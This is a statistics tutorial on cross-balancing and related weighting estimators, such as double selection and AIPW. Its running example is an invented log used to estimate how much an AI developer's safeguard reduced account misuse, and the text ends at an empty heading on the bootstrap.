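In 2007 the statistician Donald Rubin argued that researchers should design observational studies the way they design randomised trials, deciding how to make the groups comparable before they see any outcomes. Aikens and colleagues point out that this order is automatic in a trial, because there are no outcomes until the design is final. A usage log already contains the outcomes, so the analyst has to deliberately keep them out of sight.

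As an exception, researchers running a trial may use outcomes from a small pilot study to improve the design, if they then leave the pilot's participants out of the main study. Ruth Heller, Paul Rosenbaum and Dylan Small applied this idea to observational data in 2009, using small planning samples. In their pilot design, Aikens and colleagues set aside some subjects, fit a prognostic model to those subjects' outcomes, and use the model to match treated and untreated subjects among the rest. They argue that a large dataset can spare the subjects set aside, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so each extra subject adds little precision.

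A usage log has many accounts but few cases of misuse, so a useful pilot needs more of the accounts than it might seem. In the invented example, a pilot with a tenth of the unprotected accounts would contain only about 48 that misused the system, too few to learn much from. A pilot with half of them would contain 240, but the estimate from balancing heavy use in the other half would then have a standard deviation of 0.093 points instead of 0.066.

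Cross-fitting allows the larger pilot without this loss. The analyst learns on one half of the data and estimates on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. In cross-balancing, each half serves as the pilot study for the other. Jin and Zubizarreta build on 2018 work by Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues on "double machine learning", which uses cross-fitting to estimate causal effects with flexible prediction models.

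### The algorithm

Cross-balancing has one form for learned features, which are the outputs of prediction models, and another for raw features selected from a dictionary (a list of candidates written down in advance). The steps are otherwise the same.

1. Split the protected accounts at random into two equal folds, and do the same with the unprotected accounts.
2. Build the features for fold 1 using only data from fold 2. For learned features, train one model on fold 2's unprotected accounts to predict misuse and another on all of fold 2 to predict protection. The features are the predicted misuse rate $\hat m(x)$ and the predicted odds of protection $\hat e(x)/(1-\hat e(x))$. For selected features, find the dictionary entries that help predict misuse and the ones that help predict protection, and keep every entry that is on either list.
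3. Compute these features for the accounts in fold 1, and find balancing weights for its unprotected accounts.
4. Exchange the folds: build features on fold 1 and compute weights for fold 2.
5. Average the weighted outcomes of all unprotected accounts to get the counterfactual rate, and subtract it from the misuse rate of the protected accounts.

Write $\mathcal{C}_1$ and $\mathcal{P}_1$ for the unprotected and protected accounts in fold 1, and $\hat\phi^{(1)}_k$ for the features built on fold 2 and applied to fold 1. The programme in step 3 is then

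$$\min_{w} \sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}_1} w_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left|\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_1|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}_1} w_i\,\hat\phi^{(1)}_k(X_i) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_1|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{P}_1}\hat\phi^{(1)}_k(X_i)\right| \le \delta_k \ \text{ for each } k, \qquad \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_1|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}_1} w_i = 1.$$

This is the earlier balancing programme, restricted to one fold. The final estimate is the same weighted average as before, but each account's weight comes from its own fold.

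Any prediction method can supply the learned features. An analyst who is unsure which model to trust can balance the outputs of several at once. For selected features, Jin and Zubizarreta try three methods. One fits a regression with the whole dictionary and keeps features with p-values below 0.05. Another starts with no features and adds them one at a time as long as a standard measure of fit improves. The third is the lasso, a regression that penalizes the size of its coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. They recommend the last two.

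The lasso can also select the features related to protection without a propensity model. Let $\hat\Sigma$ contain the average products of each pair of features among unprotected accounts, and let $\bar x_1$ contain the average features of protected accounts. The analyst finds the coefficients $\lambda$ that minimise

$$\lambda^\top\hat\Sigma\lambda - 2\lambda^\top\bar x_1 + \nu\sum_k|\lambda_k|$$

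and keeps the features whose coefficients are not zero. This turns out to be the balancing programme again, in another form. The weights $\lambda^\top x$ balance the whole dictionary with a tolerance of $\nu/2$, and a feature gets a nonzero coefficient only if its weighted average ends up exactly at the limit of the tolerance. In effect, the analyst balances the whole dictionary loosely on one fold to find out which features need attention, then balances just those features tightly on the other.

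The two forms also combine. An analyst can add an estimated prognostic score to the dictionary as one more candidate.

### Which protected accounts set the target?

The programme above averages the features over the protected accounts in the fold being weighted. Jin and Zubizarreta's printed version averages over all protected accounts, each with the features computed for its own fold, but their proofs use only those in the fold being weighted. The difference matters for learned features because the two folds have different models.

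Suppose the model trained on fold 2 predicts misuse rates of 2% for heavy users and 0.5% for light users. In fold 1, a few more heavy users happened to misuse the system, so the model trained there predicts 2.2% and 0.5%. Each model scores the accounts in the other fold. Half of the protected accounts in each fold are heavy users, so their average score is 1.25% in fold 1 and 1.35% in fold 2. Averaging over all protected accounts gives a target of 1.30% for both folds. To reach it, the weights must bring the share of heavy users to 53% in fold 1 and 47% in fold 2, although the correct share is 50% in both.

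These two errors nearly cancel in the final estimate. The more serious problem is that fold 1's weights now depend on fold 1's outcomes, a dependence the split was supposed to prevent. This happens because the model that scored half of the protected accounts in the target was trained on those outcomes.

Applying fold 1's features to every protected account would create a different problem. The model of protection was trained on fold 2's accounts and their protection status, so a flexible model would give fold 2's protected accounts odds that are too high. Averaging within the fold avoids both problems and loses almost no precision, since each protected account still contributes to one fold's target. With selected features the choice matters less, because a raw feature such as account age means the same thing in both folds.

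### Why the split works

Outcome reuse does its damage through the weighted noise. In cross-balancing, the weights for fold 1 depend on everything in fold 2, and on the features and protection status of the accounts in fold 1. They do not depend on fold 1's outcomes. Once we hold all those inputs fixed, the weights are fixed numbers, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_1|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}_1}\hat w_i\,\varepsilon_i \;\middle|\; \text{fold 2, and } X, T \text{ in fold 1}\right] = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_1|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}_1}\hat w_i\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i\mid X_i] = 0.$$

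The same holds for fold 2 with the roles swapped, so the noise in the final average also has mean zero. The first equality requires the noise in one account's outcome to be independent of the other accounts, which is not guaranteed in a real log.

In the earlier example with a learned risk score, a fraction $a$ of each account's own noise ended up in its score. Cross-balancing makes $a$ zero, because the model is fitted without the outcomes of the accounts it scores.

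If the learned score is inaccurate, balancing it leaves some imbalance in the true prognostic score. Suppose the learned score equals the true score plus random errors whose variance is a tenth of the true score's, and that the errors have the same average in both groups. Balancing the learned score then closes only 1/1.1 of the gap between the groups, or 0.41 of the 0.45 points, so the estimated counterfactual rate is 1.21%. For this reason, cross-balancing also balances the other learned feature, the odds of protection. In the example, the true odds take one value for heavy users and another for light users. If the model of protection is accurate, balancing its odds also balances heavy use, even when the estimated prognostic score is poor.

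### A worked run with selected features

Suppose the invented developer's analyst now uses the selected-feature form. Each fold has 20,000 protected and 30,000 unprotected accounts. The dictionary has 200 features, including heavy use and the region where the rollout started. The other 198 have no real connection with misuse or protection, but the analyst doesn't know that. For simplicity, each fold contains exactly half of the heavy users and half of the accounts in each region.

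On fold 2, the lasso selects heavy use and the share of messages sent at night as predictors of misuse, and heavy use and region as predictors of protection. The analyst therefore balances these three features in fold 1. On fold 1, the lasso again selects heavy use and region, but with average message length and number of devices instead of night-time messages, so the analyst balances four features in fold 2. The averages of the features selected by chance differ between the groups only by luck. Balancing one of them typically moves a fold's estimate by less than 0.001 percentage points, so we can leave them out of the calculation.

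Exactly balancing heavy use and region gives the same four weights in both folds. For example, heavy users in the rollout region make up 30% of the protected group but only 6% of the unprotected group, which would give each a weight of 5 if the weights didn't have to be a linear function of the features. With that restriction, the weight is 3.5. Earlier we assumed that misuse was spread across the regions exactly in proportion, so that of the 480 unprotected accounts that misused the system, 144 would be in the rollout region. Here we allow for chance variation and put 148 there.

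| Unprotected accounts | Weight | Misused the system, fold 1 | Misused the system, fold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, rollout region | 3.500 | 34 | 40 |
| Heavy, elsewhere | 2.071 | 81 | 85 |
| Light, rollout region | 1.625 | 38 | 36 |
| Light, elsewhere | 0.196 | 92 | 74 |
| Weighted total | | 366.6 | 389.1 |
| Estimated counterfactual rate | | 1.22% | 1.30% |

The two folds average 1.26%. The protected accounts' misuse rate was 0.625%, so the estimated effect is −0.635 percentage points, which means the safeguard prevented misuse in about 254 accounts. The true figures are −0.625 percentage points and 250 accounts.

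The estimates for the two folds differ by 0.08 points, which is no cause for concern. Each fold's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.10 points, so a typical difference is around 0.14. A much larger difference would suggest a problem, such as a few accounts with huge weights in one fold.

Balancing region did not help in this run. Jin and Zubizarreta still advise keeping features related to protection, because the search for predictors of misuse can miss a feature that matters, especially with only about 240 cases per fold. If that feature also predicts protection, it gets a second chance to be selected.

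### How tight should the balance be?

In their simulations with selected features, Jin and Zubizarreta use a tolerance of 0.01 for every feature. How much imbalance this allows depends on the feature's scale. If heavy use is coded as 0 or 1, the weighted share of heavy users may miss its target by one percentage point, which causes an error of up to 0.015 points in the counterfactual rate. For an estimated prognostic score, the same tolerance would result in no adjustment, because the two groups' average scores differ by only 0.0045 before weighting and equal weights already meet the condition.

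Dividing each feature by its standard deviation solves this. In the example, a tolerance of 0.01 standard deviations then limits the error to 0.006 points, whether the analyst balances heavy use or the true prognostic score.

A loose tolerance biases the estimates for both folds towards the unadjusted rate. Averaging the two estimates halves the variance but leaves this bias unchanged. The tolerance that minimises the error in a single fold is therefore too loose for the final estimate.

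There is no settled method for choosing the tolerance when there are many features. Bruns-Smith, Dukes and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression*, call tuning an open problem for closely related estimators. These estimators use an outcome regression to correct for any imbalance the weights leave. If the weights and the regression are both linear in the same features, the result equals that of a single linear regression. Tightening the balance moves that regression's coefficients towards those of ordinary least squares, and exact balance makes them identical.

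Cross-balancing doesn't fit a separate outcome regression, but balancing the features exactly has the same effect. If negative weights are allowed, each fold's estimate is the one that least squares would give with the selected features. This is reasonable with three or four features and 30,000 accounts, but it could be very noisy with hundreds of features and 240 cases of misuse.

Analysts often tune a model by cross-validation, trying several settings and scoring each on data left out of the fitting. Bruns-Smith and colleagues warn against doing this for the weights alone. Cross-validation can set the penalty on the weights, which plays the role of the tolerance, to exactly zero, so the researcher unintentionally gets ordinary least squares. They show this in a reanalysis of a well-known job-training study. Based on their theory and simulations, they favour using the same penalty for the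 weights as for the outcome regression.

Yang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation*, instead choose the penalty that minimises an estimate of the error in the counterfactual mean itself. With $K$ features, a remaining gap $\Delta_k$ in each, and weights $\gamma_i$ that add up to one, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{r^2}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k^2 + s^2\sum_i\gamma_i^2,$$

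where $r^2$ measures how strongly the features predict the outcome together and $s^2$ is the variance of the noise. The left-hand term is the cost of leftover imbalance, and the right-hand term is the cost of uneven weights. Both are in the same units, so the analyst can try a range of penalties and see where the sum is lowest. Yang and colleagues also split the treated units, using some to build the weights and others to estimate the error, because weights that fit one set of treated units closely may fit the wider population less well.

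Their method tunes a regression correction added to existing weights, so it would have to be adapted to set a tolerance. An analyst who tried this in cross-balancing would have to estimate $r^2$ and $s^2$ on the opposite fold. Otherwise a fold's outcomes would again influence its own weights, through the tolerance. The formula also assumes that the features' coefficients are of similar size on average. This assumption fits the invented log poorly, because only heavy use predicts the outcome there, but a gap in region would count as much as a gap in heavy use.

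### Should weights be allowed to go below zero?

The programme allows negative weights. In the worked run the smallest weight was 0.196, for light users outside the rollout region. Suppose the analyst also balanced a third feature, unrelated to the other two and, like region, present in 60% of protected and 30% of unprotected accounts. Light users outside the region who also lacked the third feature would then get a weight of −0.23. Each case of misuse among them would lower the estimated counterfactual rate, which is hard to explain. With rare outcomes and many negative weights, the estimated rate could fall below zero.

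The analyst can also require that no weight be negative, which keeps the estimate within the range of the observed outcomes. Bruns-Smith and colleagues show that this is equivalent to trimming the sample, since accounts that would have had negative weights tend to get a weight of zero and drop out of the comparison. The requirement makes the programme impossible to solve if no mixture of unprotected accounts resembles the protected group closely enough. This failure alerts the analyst to a poor match that negative weights would have hidden by extrapolating. Jin and Zubizarreta required positive weights in their simulations with selected features and found similar results without the requirement.

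### Expert judgement and balance checks

A selection method can leave out a feature that abuse investigators consider essential. Jin and Zubizarreta recommend adding it to the list in both folds. If the feature turns out not to matter, the estimate loses some precision, as with region. But the investigators should name their features before they study the cases in this log, because a list based on the misuse in both folds would reintroduce outcome reuse.

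After weighting, the analyst should check the unselected features. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the feature's standard deviation. In a study of binge drinking and blood pressure, Jin and Zubizarreta find that weighting also brought most of the unselected features much closer to balance, although the programme did not require it. The check does not use outcomes, so it does not interfere with the split.

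Some imbalance will always remain by chance. In one fold of the worked run, an unrelated feature would typically be off by about 0.01 standard deviations, and the worst of nearly 200 by about 0.03. If a feature is off by 0.1 standard deviations, the analyst can estimate the resulting error by multiplying that gap by the feature's regression coefficient from the opposite fold. A coefficient of 0.1 percentage points per standard deviation would mean an error of about 0.01 points, too small to justify another balance condition. If the coefficient were ten times as large, the error would be about 0.1 points, and the analyst should add a balance condition for the feature and recompute the weights.

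## When are the estimate and its confidence interval valid?

Cross-balancing gives an estimate from any log, even if it balances the wrong features. Jin and Zubizarreta prove that, in a large log, the estimate gets close to the true counterfactual rate if the features capture how either misuse or protection depends on the account. Their guarantee that the confidence interval is valid requires features that capture both, accurately enough that the remaining bias is small compared with the random error.

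The guarantees require no interference, no unmeasured confounding, and overlap, as assumed at the beginning. They also require accounts to be independent draws from one population, which they are not if one person runs twenty of them.

### When the estimate is consistent

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the sample grows. Suppose that the learned features converge to some fixed functions $\phi^*(x)$, however slowly, and that the tolerance shrinks to zero. Under Theorem 3.1, the cross-balancing estimate then converges too, and its limit is the true $\theta_0$ if at least one of these equations holds for some fixed coefficients:

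$$\frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)} = \lambda^\top\phi^*(x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad m_0(x) = \beta^\top\phi^*(x).$$

In other words, some weighted sum of the features must reproduce the odds of protection or the prognostic score. (The features include a constant, because the weights must average one.)

Balancing the prognostic score is enough to remove systematic error, because imbalance in that score is the only source of such error. Weights that balance every feature also balance the score, since it is a weighted sum of the features.

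The argument for the odds of protection is less direct. The minimum-variance weights are always a linear function of the features, and in a large sample only one such function balances all the features. The true weights $w^*$ balance everything, so if they are also linear in the features, they must be the minimum-variance weights.

If neither equation holds, the estimate usually converges to the wrong number, as it would in the invented log if the analyst balanced only region.

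### What a confidence interval requires

Theorem 3.3 covers confidence intervals for learned features. Its main conditions are

$$\|\hat\phi^{(k)}-\phi^*\| = o_P(n^{-1/4}), \qquad \delta_n = o(n^{-1/2}), \qquad w^* = \lambda^\top\phi^* \ \text{ and }\ m_0 = \beta^\top\phi^*.$$

The double bars stand for the root-mean-square difference across accounts, and the little-o notation means "shrinks faster than". The features must converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the tolerance must shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, and the features must reproduce both functions in the limit. Under these conditions, $\sqrt n(\hat\theta_0-\theta_0)$ approaches a normal distribution with mean zero, and the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate has 95% coverage in large samples.

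The fourth root appears because the bias from imperfect features is roughly the error in the weights times the error in the prognostic score, averaged over unprotected accounts. If each error is smaller than $n^{-1/4}$, their product is smaller than $n^{-1/2}$, the rate at which random error shrinks. This condition allows random forests and other flexible methods, which typically learn more slowly than a regression with a short, fixed list of features.

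For $n = 60{,}000$, the number of unprotected accounts, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.064 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.0041. Counting all 100,000 accounts would be equally justified and would give 0.056 and 0.0032. These numbers are guides rather than tests, because the theorem describes what happens as $n$ grows and doesn't specify constants. The comparison between a model's error and these numbers also depends on the outcome's units. In the invented log, a useless model that predicts no misuse by anybody has a root-mean-square error of 0.01, far below 0.064.

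Comparing the possible bias with the standard error is more informative. The bias is at most about the product of the root-mean-square errors in the weights and in the predicted misuse rates. If the weights are typically off by 0.1 and the predicted rates by 0.1 percentage points, the bias is at most about 0.01 points, which is small compared with the standard error of 0.066. But an analyst with a real log knows neither root-mean-square error, because the true weights and the true prognostic score are unknown.

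Redundant features also violate the theorem's conditions. If an analyst balances the outputs of several models, any two that learn the prognostic score well will converge to the same function. A model of the prognostic score can also be redundant with a model of the odds of protection. In the simplest version of the invented log, without region, heavy use alone determines both an account's expected misuse and its chance of protection, so the two features are perfectly correlated. Dropping one of two redundant features fixes the problem without losing information.

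Parametric models, such as a logistic regression with a fixed list of features, are an exception. They converge quickly even when they are wrong, but to the wrong function. If all the learned features come from such models, the estimate is approximately normal around the truth as long as either the misuse model or the protection model is correct. Its variance may then differ from the variance in Theorem 3.3, because chance errors in fitting the models can affect the estimate.

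### Conditions for selected features

When the analyst selects raw features from a dictionary, the question is how well the selected set $\hat S$ can stand in for the two functions. For any function $f$, the approximation error is

$$\epsilon(\hat S; f) = \min_{\eta}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(X)-\eta^\top X_{\hat S}\right)^2 \mid T=0\right]},$$

the root-mean-square error of the best weighted sum of selected features. For consistency, Theorem 4.1 requires this error to vanish for either the true weights or the prognostic score, and the number of selected features to grow more slowly than the number of accounts. For a confidence interval, Theorem 4.2 requires both errors to vanish, with

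$$\epsilon(\hat S; w^*)\cdot\epsilon(\hat S; m_0) = o_P(n^{-1/2}).$$

Neither function has to be exactly linear, and the selection method doesn't have to find every feature that matters. A very good approximation of one function can make up for a mediocre approximation of the other.

Theorem 4.1 requires a tolerance of at least the order of $\sqrt{\log|\hat S|/n}$, which keeps the weights stable even if the selected features are strongly correlated. Theorem 4.2 requires a tolerance smaller than $n^{-1/2}$, so it must instead limit the number of selected features and their correlation, with no feature nearly a combination of the others. If both approximation errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, it is enough for $|\hat S|\log|\hat S|$ to grow no faster than $\sqrt n$. For $n = 60{,}000$ that suggests about 60 features, though this too is only a guide.

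Two further conditions could easily fail in a usage log. First, the features must have thin tails, like those of a normal distribution. Message counts have heavier tails because a few accounts send thousands of times more messages than the typical account, but capping the counts or sorting accounts into bands solves this. Second, the true weights must stay below a fixed ceiling, so propensity scores must stay a fixed distance below 1. With the group sizes of the invented log, an account with a 99% chance of protection would have a true weight of 148.5. The estimate would then depend heavily on whether a few such accounts misused the system.

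### A confounder that outcomes fail to reveal

Splitting the data stops an account's own outcome from influencing its weight. But the interval can still be wrong if the analyst selects features only for their link with misuse, because this can miss a feature that the estimate should adjust for.

In a simpler hypothetical log with the same group sizes, the only feature that matters is whether the customer reaches the system from their own software, through the system's programming interface (API). 40% of unprotected accounts and 90% of protected ones use the API. Without the safeguard, 1.06% of API accounts and 0.96% of the others would misuse the system, so the counterfactual rate is 1.05%, while the unprotected accounts' rate is 1.00%. The safeguard prevents 40% of misuse.

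In a fold with 30,000 unprotected accounts, the estimated difference between API accounts and the rest has a standard error of about 0.117 points. The true difference is 0.1 points, so the t-statistic is typically around 0.9. A test at the 5% level would keep the feature in about one fold in seven.

When both folds drop the feature, no features remain to balance, and the estimated counterfactual rate is 1.00%. The bias is 0.05 percentage points and the standard error of the estimated safeguard effect is 0.057 percentage points, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true effect only about 86% of the time.

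We can check this case against Theorem 4.2. Without the API feature, the approximation error is 0.00049 for the prognostic score and 1.02 for the true weights. Their product is 0.0005, which equals the bias of 0.05 percentage points. This bias is only an eighth of $n^{-1/2}$, but it is large enough to invalidate the confidence interval because rare outcomes make the standard error much smaller than $n^{-1/2}$ too.

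A log 16 times as large would usually be large enough to detect this feature, since its t-statistic would be about 3.4. But the standard error would also be a quarter as large, so a feature with an effect of 0.025 points would then cause the same problem. At every sample size, some effects are too weak to detect reliably but strong enough to distort the interval.

### Selecting on protection as well

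Cross-balancing guards against such misses by also searching for features that predict protection. In the API example, the gap of 50 percentage points between the groups is about 140 standard errors from zero in each fold, so this search will practically always find the feature. Balancing it removes the bias and restores coverage to 95%. The standard error rises from 0.057 to 0.072 points, but the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and noise, falls slightly, from 0.076 to 0.072 points.

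Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012) introduced this idea in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls* and call it double selection. They select the variables that predict treatment, select the variables that predict the outcome, and then regress the outcome on the treatment and the union of the two sets.

Using both searches works because a feature that both miss is probably only weakly linked to treatment and to outcome. Each link is at most a few standard errors in size, and standard errors shrink like $n^{-1/2}$. The bias from omitting the feature is roughly the product of the two links, so it shrinks like $1/n$ and soon becomes negligible. If we search on outcomes alone, a missed feature can still be strongly linked to treatment.

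Belloni and colleagues show the difference with 10,000 simulated datasets. After selection on a single equation, the distribution of the estimates has two peaks, as one would expect when a confounder enters the regression in some datasets but not in others. After double selection, the distribution is very close to normal. According to the paper's *Supplementary Appendix* (2013), single selection is appealing because it is more precise when a variable that predicts treatment has no effect on the outcome. It becomes unreliable when that effect may be small but not zero.

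Double selection can change a conclusion drawn from real data. Belloni and colleagues reanalyze a 2001 study by John Donohue and Steven Levitt of the effect of abortion on crime in US states, which used eight control variables. Double selection picked between eight and fourteen, depending on the type of crime, and the key addition was a state's initial abortion rate. With these controls, the estimate became too imprecise to separate the effect of abortion from the effect of other persistent differences between states.

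Their method doesn't split the data, though they note that splitting would relax their limit on how many variables may matter. They also let researchers add their own variables, as long as these don't greatly outnumber the selected ones. The same caution seems sensible when abuse investigators add features to a cross-balancing analysis.

Bruns-Smith and colleagues find that some estimators combining an outcome regression with balancing weights have a "double selection" property when the weighting model uses a lasso penalty. These estimators select features through both the outcome regression and the weighting model, without a separate selection step.

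Rare outcomes strengthen the case for selecting features that predict protection. *An application of the Causal Roadmap in two safety monitoring case studies* describes a drug safety analysis in which outcome events were so rare that the researchers struggled to fit large outcome models, so they relied on the treatment model for most of the adjustment. A developer with 240 cases of misuse per fold but 20,000 protected accounts is in a similar position and will usually learn much more about protection than about misuse.

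### The case against features related only to protection

Some analysts would not balance region in the invented log. Hahn and Herren (2022), in *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects*, distinguish confounders, which affect both treatment and outcome, from purely prognostic variables, which affect only the outcome, and instruments, which affect only the treatment. Region is an instrument, so adjusting for it removes no bias and makes the weights more uneven.

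Statisticians disagree about whether to adjust for instruments. In *Outcome-Informed Weighting for Robust ATE Estimation*, Yang and Evans (2025) list some of the conflicting advice, which ranges from adjusting for everything measured before treatment to adjusting only for variables that affect the outcome. They also cite Judea Pearl's warning that adjusting for an instrument can amplify bias from unmeasured confounders.

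In a linear regression, this amplification happens because adjusting for region removes variation in protection that does not bias the estimate, so the hidden confounder accounts for a larger share of what is left. If region explains a fraction $R^2$ of the variation in protection and is unrelated to the hidden confounder, the adjustment multiplies the hidden bias by $1/(1-R^2)$. In the invented log, $R^2$ is about 0.09, so the bias would grow by about a tenth. If region explained half of the variation, the bias would double.

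The outcome-adaptive lasso, which Susan Shortreed and Ashkan Ertefaie proposed in 2017, tries to keep confounders and leave out instruments. Choi and Brookhart (2025), in *Modeling Versus Balancing Approaches to Addressing Instrumental Variables in Weighting*, describe how it works. The analyst first regresses the outcome on all the features and records each coefficient $\hat\alpha_j$. The analyst then fits a logistic model of treatment by choosing the coefficients $\beta$ that maximise

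$$\text{log-likelihood}(\beta) - \lambda\sum_j |\hat\alpha_j|^{-\gamma}\,|\beta_j|, \qquad \gamma>1.$$

A feature with a small outcome coefficient gets a large penalty, which tends to push it out of the treatment model even if it predicts treatment well. With $\gamma = 2$, for example, a coefficient one tenth the size gets a penalty a hundred times as large. The analyst sets $\lambda$ by comparing the balance that different values achieve, weighting each feature by $|\hat\alpha_j|$. *Adaptive Sparsening and Smoothing of the Treatment Model for Longitudinal Causal Inference* (Schnitzer, Talbot and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to treatments that change over time, such as a safeguard that the developer switches on and off for the same account.

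This penalty would probably also remove the API feature from the earlier example, because its link with misuse is weak. The outcome-adaptive lasso becomes nearly certain to select all the confounders as the sample grows, but only if their effects stay fixed. At any given sample size, it can miss weak confounders.

Balancing weights reduce the error added by keeping instruments among the adjustment features. Choi and Brookhart simulated studies of 500 people with 20 features, two of which were strong instruments. They compared each method's mean squared error with that of an estimator that used exactly the right features and a logistic model of treatment.

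| Method | Uncorrelated features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic model, right features plus the two instruments | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Logistic model, all 20 features | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Outcome-adaptive lasso | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Stable balancing weights, all 20 features | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The balancing weights did best, although they balanced both instruments and 14 irrelevant features. Minimising their variance keeps them from becoming as extreme as weights from a logistic model. Cross-balancing uses the same kind of weights, so balancing unnecessary features should add similarly little noise to its estimate. In the invented log, adjusting for region as well as heavy use raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.066 to 0.070 points.

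Much of the disagreement depends on whether the analyst already knows which features affect the outcome. *G-computation, propensity score-based methods, and targeted maximum likelihood estimator for causal inference*, a simulation study, supports adjusting for all the causes of the outcome and nothing else. But the causes were known in its simulations, and it limits this conclusion to settings where the models are correct and overlap holds. An analyst who has to discover the causes of misuse from a few hundred cases will miss some, and selecting features that predict protection picks up the missed causes that would bias the estimate most.

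For a safeguard log, balancing both sets by default therefore seems best. An analyst can drop a feature such as region if the history of the rollout gives good reason to think the feature is unrelated to misuse, but a non-significant coefficient in the same log is not enough to justify dropping it.

### Comparison with AIPW

Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) uses the same two learned models in a different way. With cross-fitting, its estimate of the counterfactual rate is

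$$\hat\theta_0^{\text{AIPW}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,T_i=1}\hat m(X_i) + \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,T_i=0}\hat w(X_i)\{Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\}.$$

The first sum predicts the protected accounts' misuse rate. The second corrects that prediction using the prediction errors among unprotected accounts, which are weighted to resemble the protected ones. The weights $\hat w$ come directly from the propensity model, whereas cross-balancing uses that model's output only as a feature to balance.

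AIPW is also consistent if either model is right. Proposition 3.2 compares the two estimators' biases under exact balance. For AIPW, the bias is the expected value of

$$\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,T_i=0}(\hat w-w^*)(X_i)\,(m_0-\hat m)(X_i),$$

the average product of the two models' errors. For cross-balancing, it is approximately the expected value of

$$\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,T_i=0}\Pi[\hat w-w^*](X_i)\;\Pi[m_0-\hat m](X_i).$$

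To apply $\Pi$, we regress each error on the balanced features within the fold and keep only the residual. This removes any part of the error that is linear in those features. The approximation ignores a term of order $1/n$ from fitting the regression.

This matters because flexible models tend to shrink their predictions towards the average, especially when trained on few cases. Suppose both models in the invented log, again without region, shrink their predictions halfway towards the average. The predicted misuse rate then falls from 2% to 1.4% for heavy users and rises from 0.5% to 0.65% for light users. The weights change from 2.5 to 1.75 and from 0.625 to 0.8125, respectively.

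AIPW averages the predictions over the protected accounts, which gives 1.025%, and adds a correction of 0.1125 points. The resulting estimate of about 1.14% leaves a quarter of the original 0.45-point gap. Cross-balancing gives the correct 1.25%, because the shrunken score still separates heavy users from light ones, and balancing its average makes the share of heavy users exactly 50%.

Real errors are not entirely linear in the features, so cross-balancing isn't guaranteed to have the smaller bias. AIPW's bias is the sum of a part that the features explain and a part they don't, and cross-balancing removes only the explained part. If the explained part were +0.03 points and the unexplained part −0.03 points, AIPW would have no bias and cross-balancing would have a bias of −0.03 points. An analyst can neither rely on such a cancellation nor rule it out.

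The choice makes no difference in very large samples. Jin and Zubizarreta prove Theorem 3.3 by showing that the gap between their estimate and an AIPW estimate that uses the true weights and true prognostic score shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. Both estimators then reach the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator can have without further assumptions.

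### The standard error

The large-sample variance of $\sqrt n(\hat\theta_0-\theta_0)$ is

$$\sigma_0^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[w^*(X)^2\,\varepsilon^2 \mid T=0\right]}{1-p} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left[m_0(X) \mid T=1\right]}{p},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is again the noise in an account's outcome. The formula that Jin and Zubizarreta print in Theorem 3.3 is slightly larger, because it doesn't subtract $\theta_0$ from the protected accounts' prognostic scores, but the variance estimator in their proof includes the corresponding step. For misuse rates near 1% the difference is negligible. For a common outcome, the printed version would make the intervals too wide.

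To estimate the variance, the analyst regresses misuse on the balanced features among the unprotected accounts of each fold and uses the fitted values $\tilde m(X_i)$ for all accounts in that fold. The squared standard error of the counterfactual rate is then

$$\frac{1}{n_0^2}\sum_{i:\,T_i=0}\hat w_i^2\,\{Y_i-\tilde m(X_i)\}^2 + \frac{1}{n_1^2}\sum_{i:\,T_i=1}\{\tilde m(X_i)-\bar m\}^2,$$

where $\bar m$ is the average fitted value of the protected accounts in the same fold. The left-hand sum measures the weighted noise. The right-hand sum measures how much the mix of protected accounts could vary by chance. In the invented log with heavy use balanced, the square roots of the two parts are about 0.066 and 0.004 points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from noise.

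This standard error applies only to the counterfactual rate. The effect of the safeguard also depends on the protected accounts' own misuse rate, which has noise of its own. For the effect, the right-hand sum becomes

$$\frac{1}{n_1^2}\sum_{i:\,T_i=1}\{Y_i-\tilde m(X_i)-\bar d\,\}^2,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of $Y_i-\tilde m(X_i)$ among the protected accounts in the fold. In the earlier worked run, which balanced heavy use and region, the standard error is about 0.070 points for the counterfactual rate and 0.080 for the effect. The estimated effect was −0.635 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.79 to −0.48 points, or between 191 and 317 accounts where misuse was prevented. Using 0.070 by mistake would give an interval with only about 91% coverage.

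The formula doesn't include a term for the randomness of feature selection. Under the conditions of Theorems 3.3 and 4.2, that randomness has too little effect to matter in large samples. *COADVISE*, a paper on choosing features in randomised trials, also gives conditions under which the usual variance formula remains valid after selection.

With many features, the usual formula can understate the variance. In *Optimal Covariate Selection and Higher-Order Accurate Inference for Randomized Experiments*, Matsushita and Otsu derive a variance term that the formula omits and that grows with the number of features. In their setting, cross-fitting removes a bias but not this term, and confidence intervals that ignore it can contain the true value much too rarely. They study only randomised experiments, but the same concern applies to an analyst who balances hundreds of features with 240 cases of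 misuse per fold.

### The bootstrap

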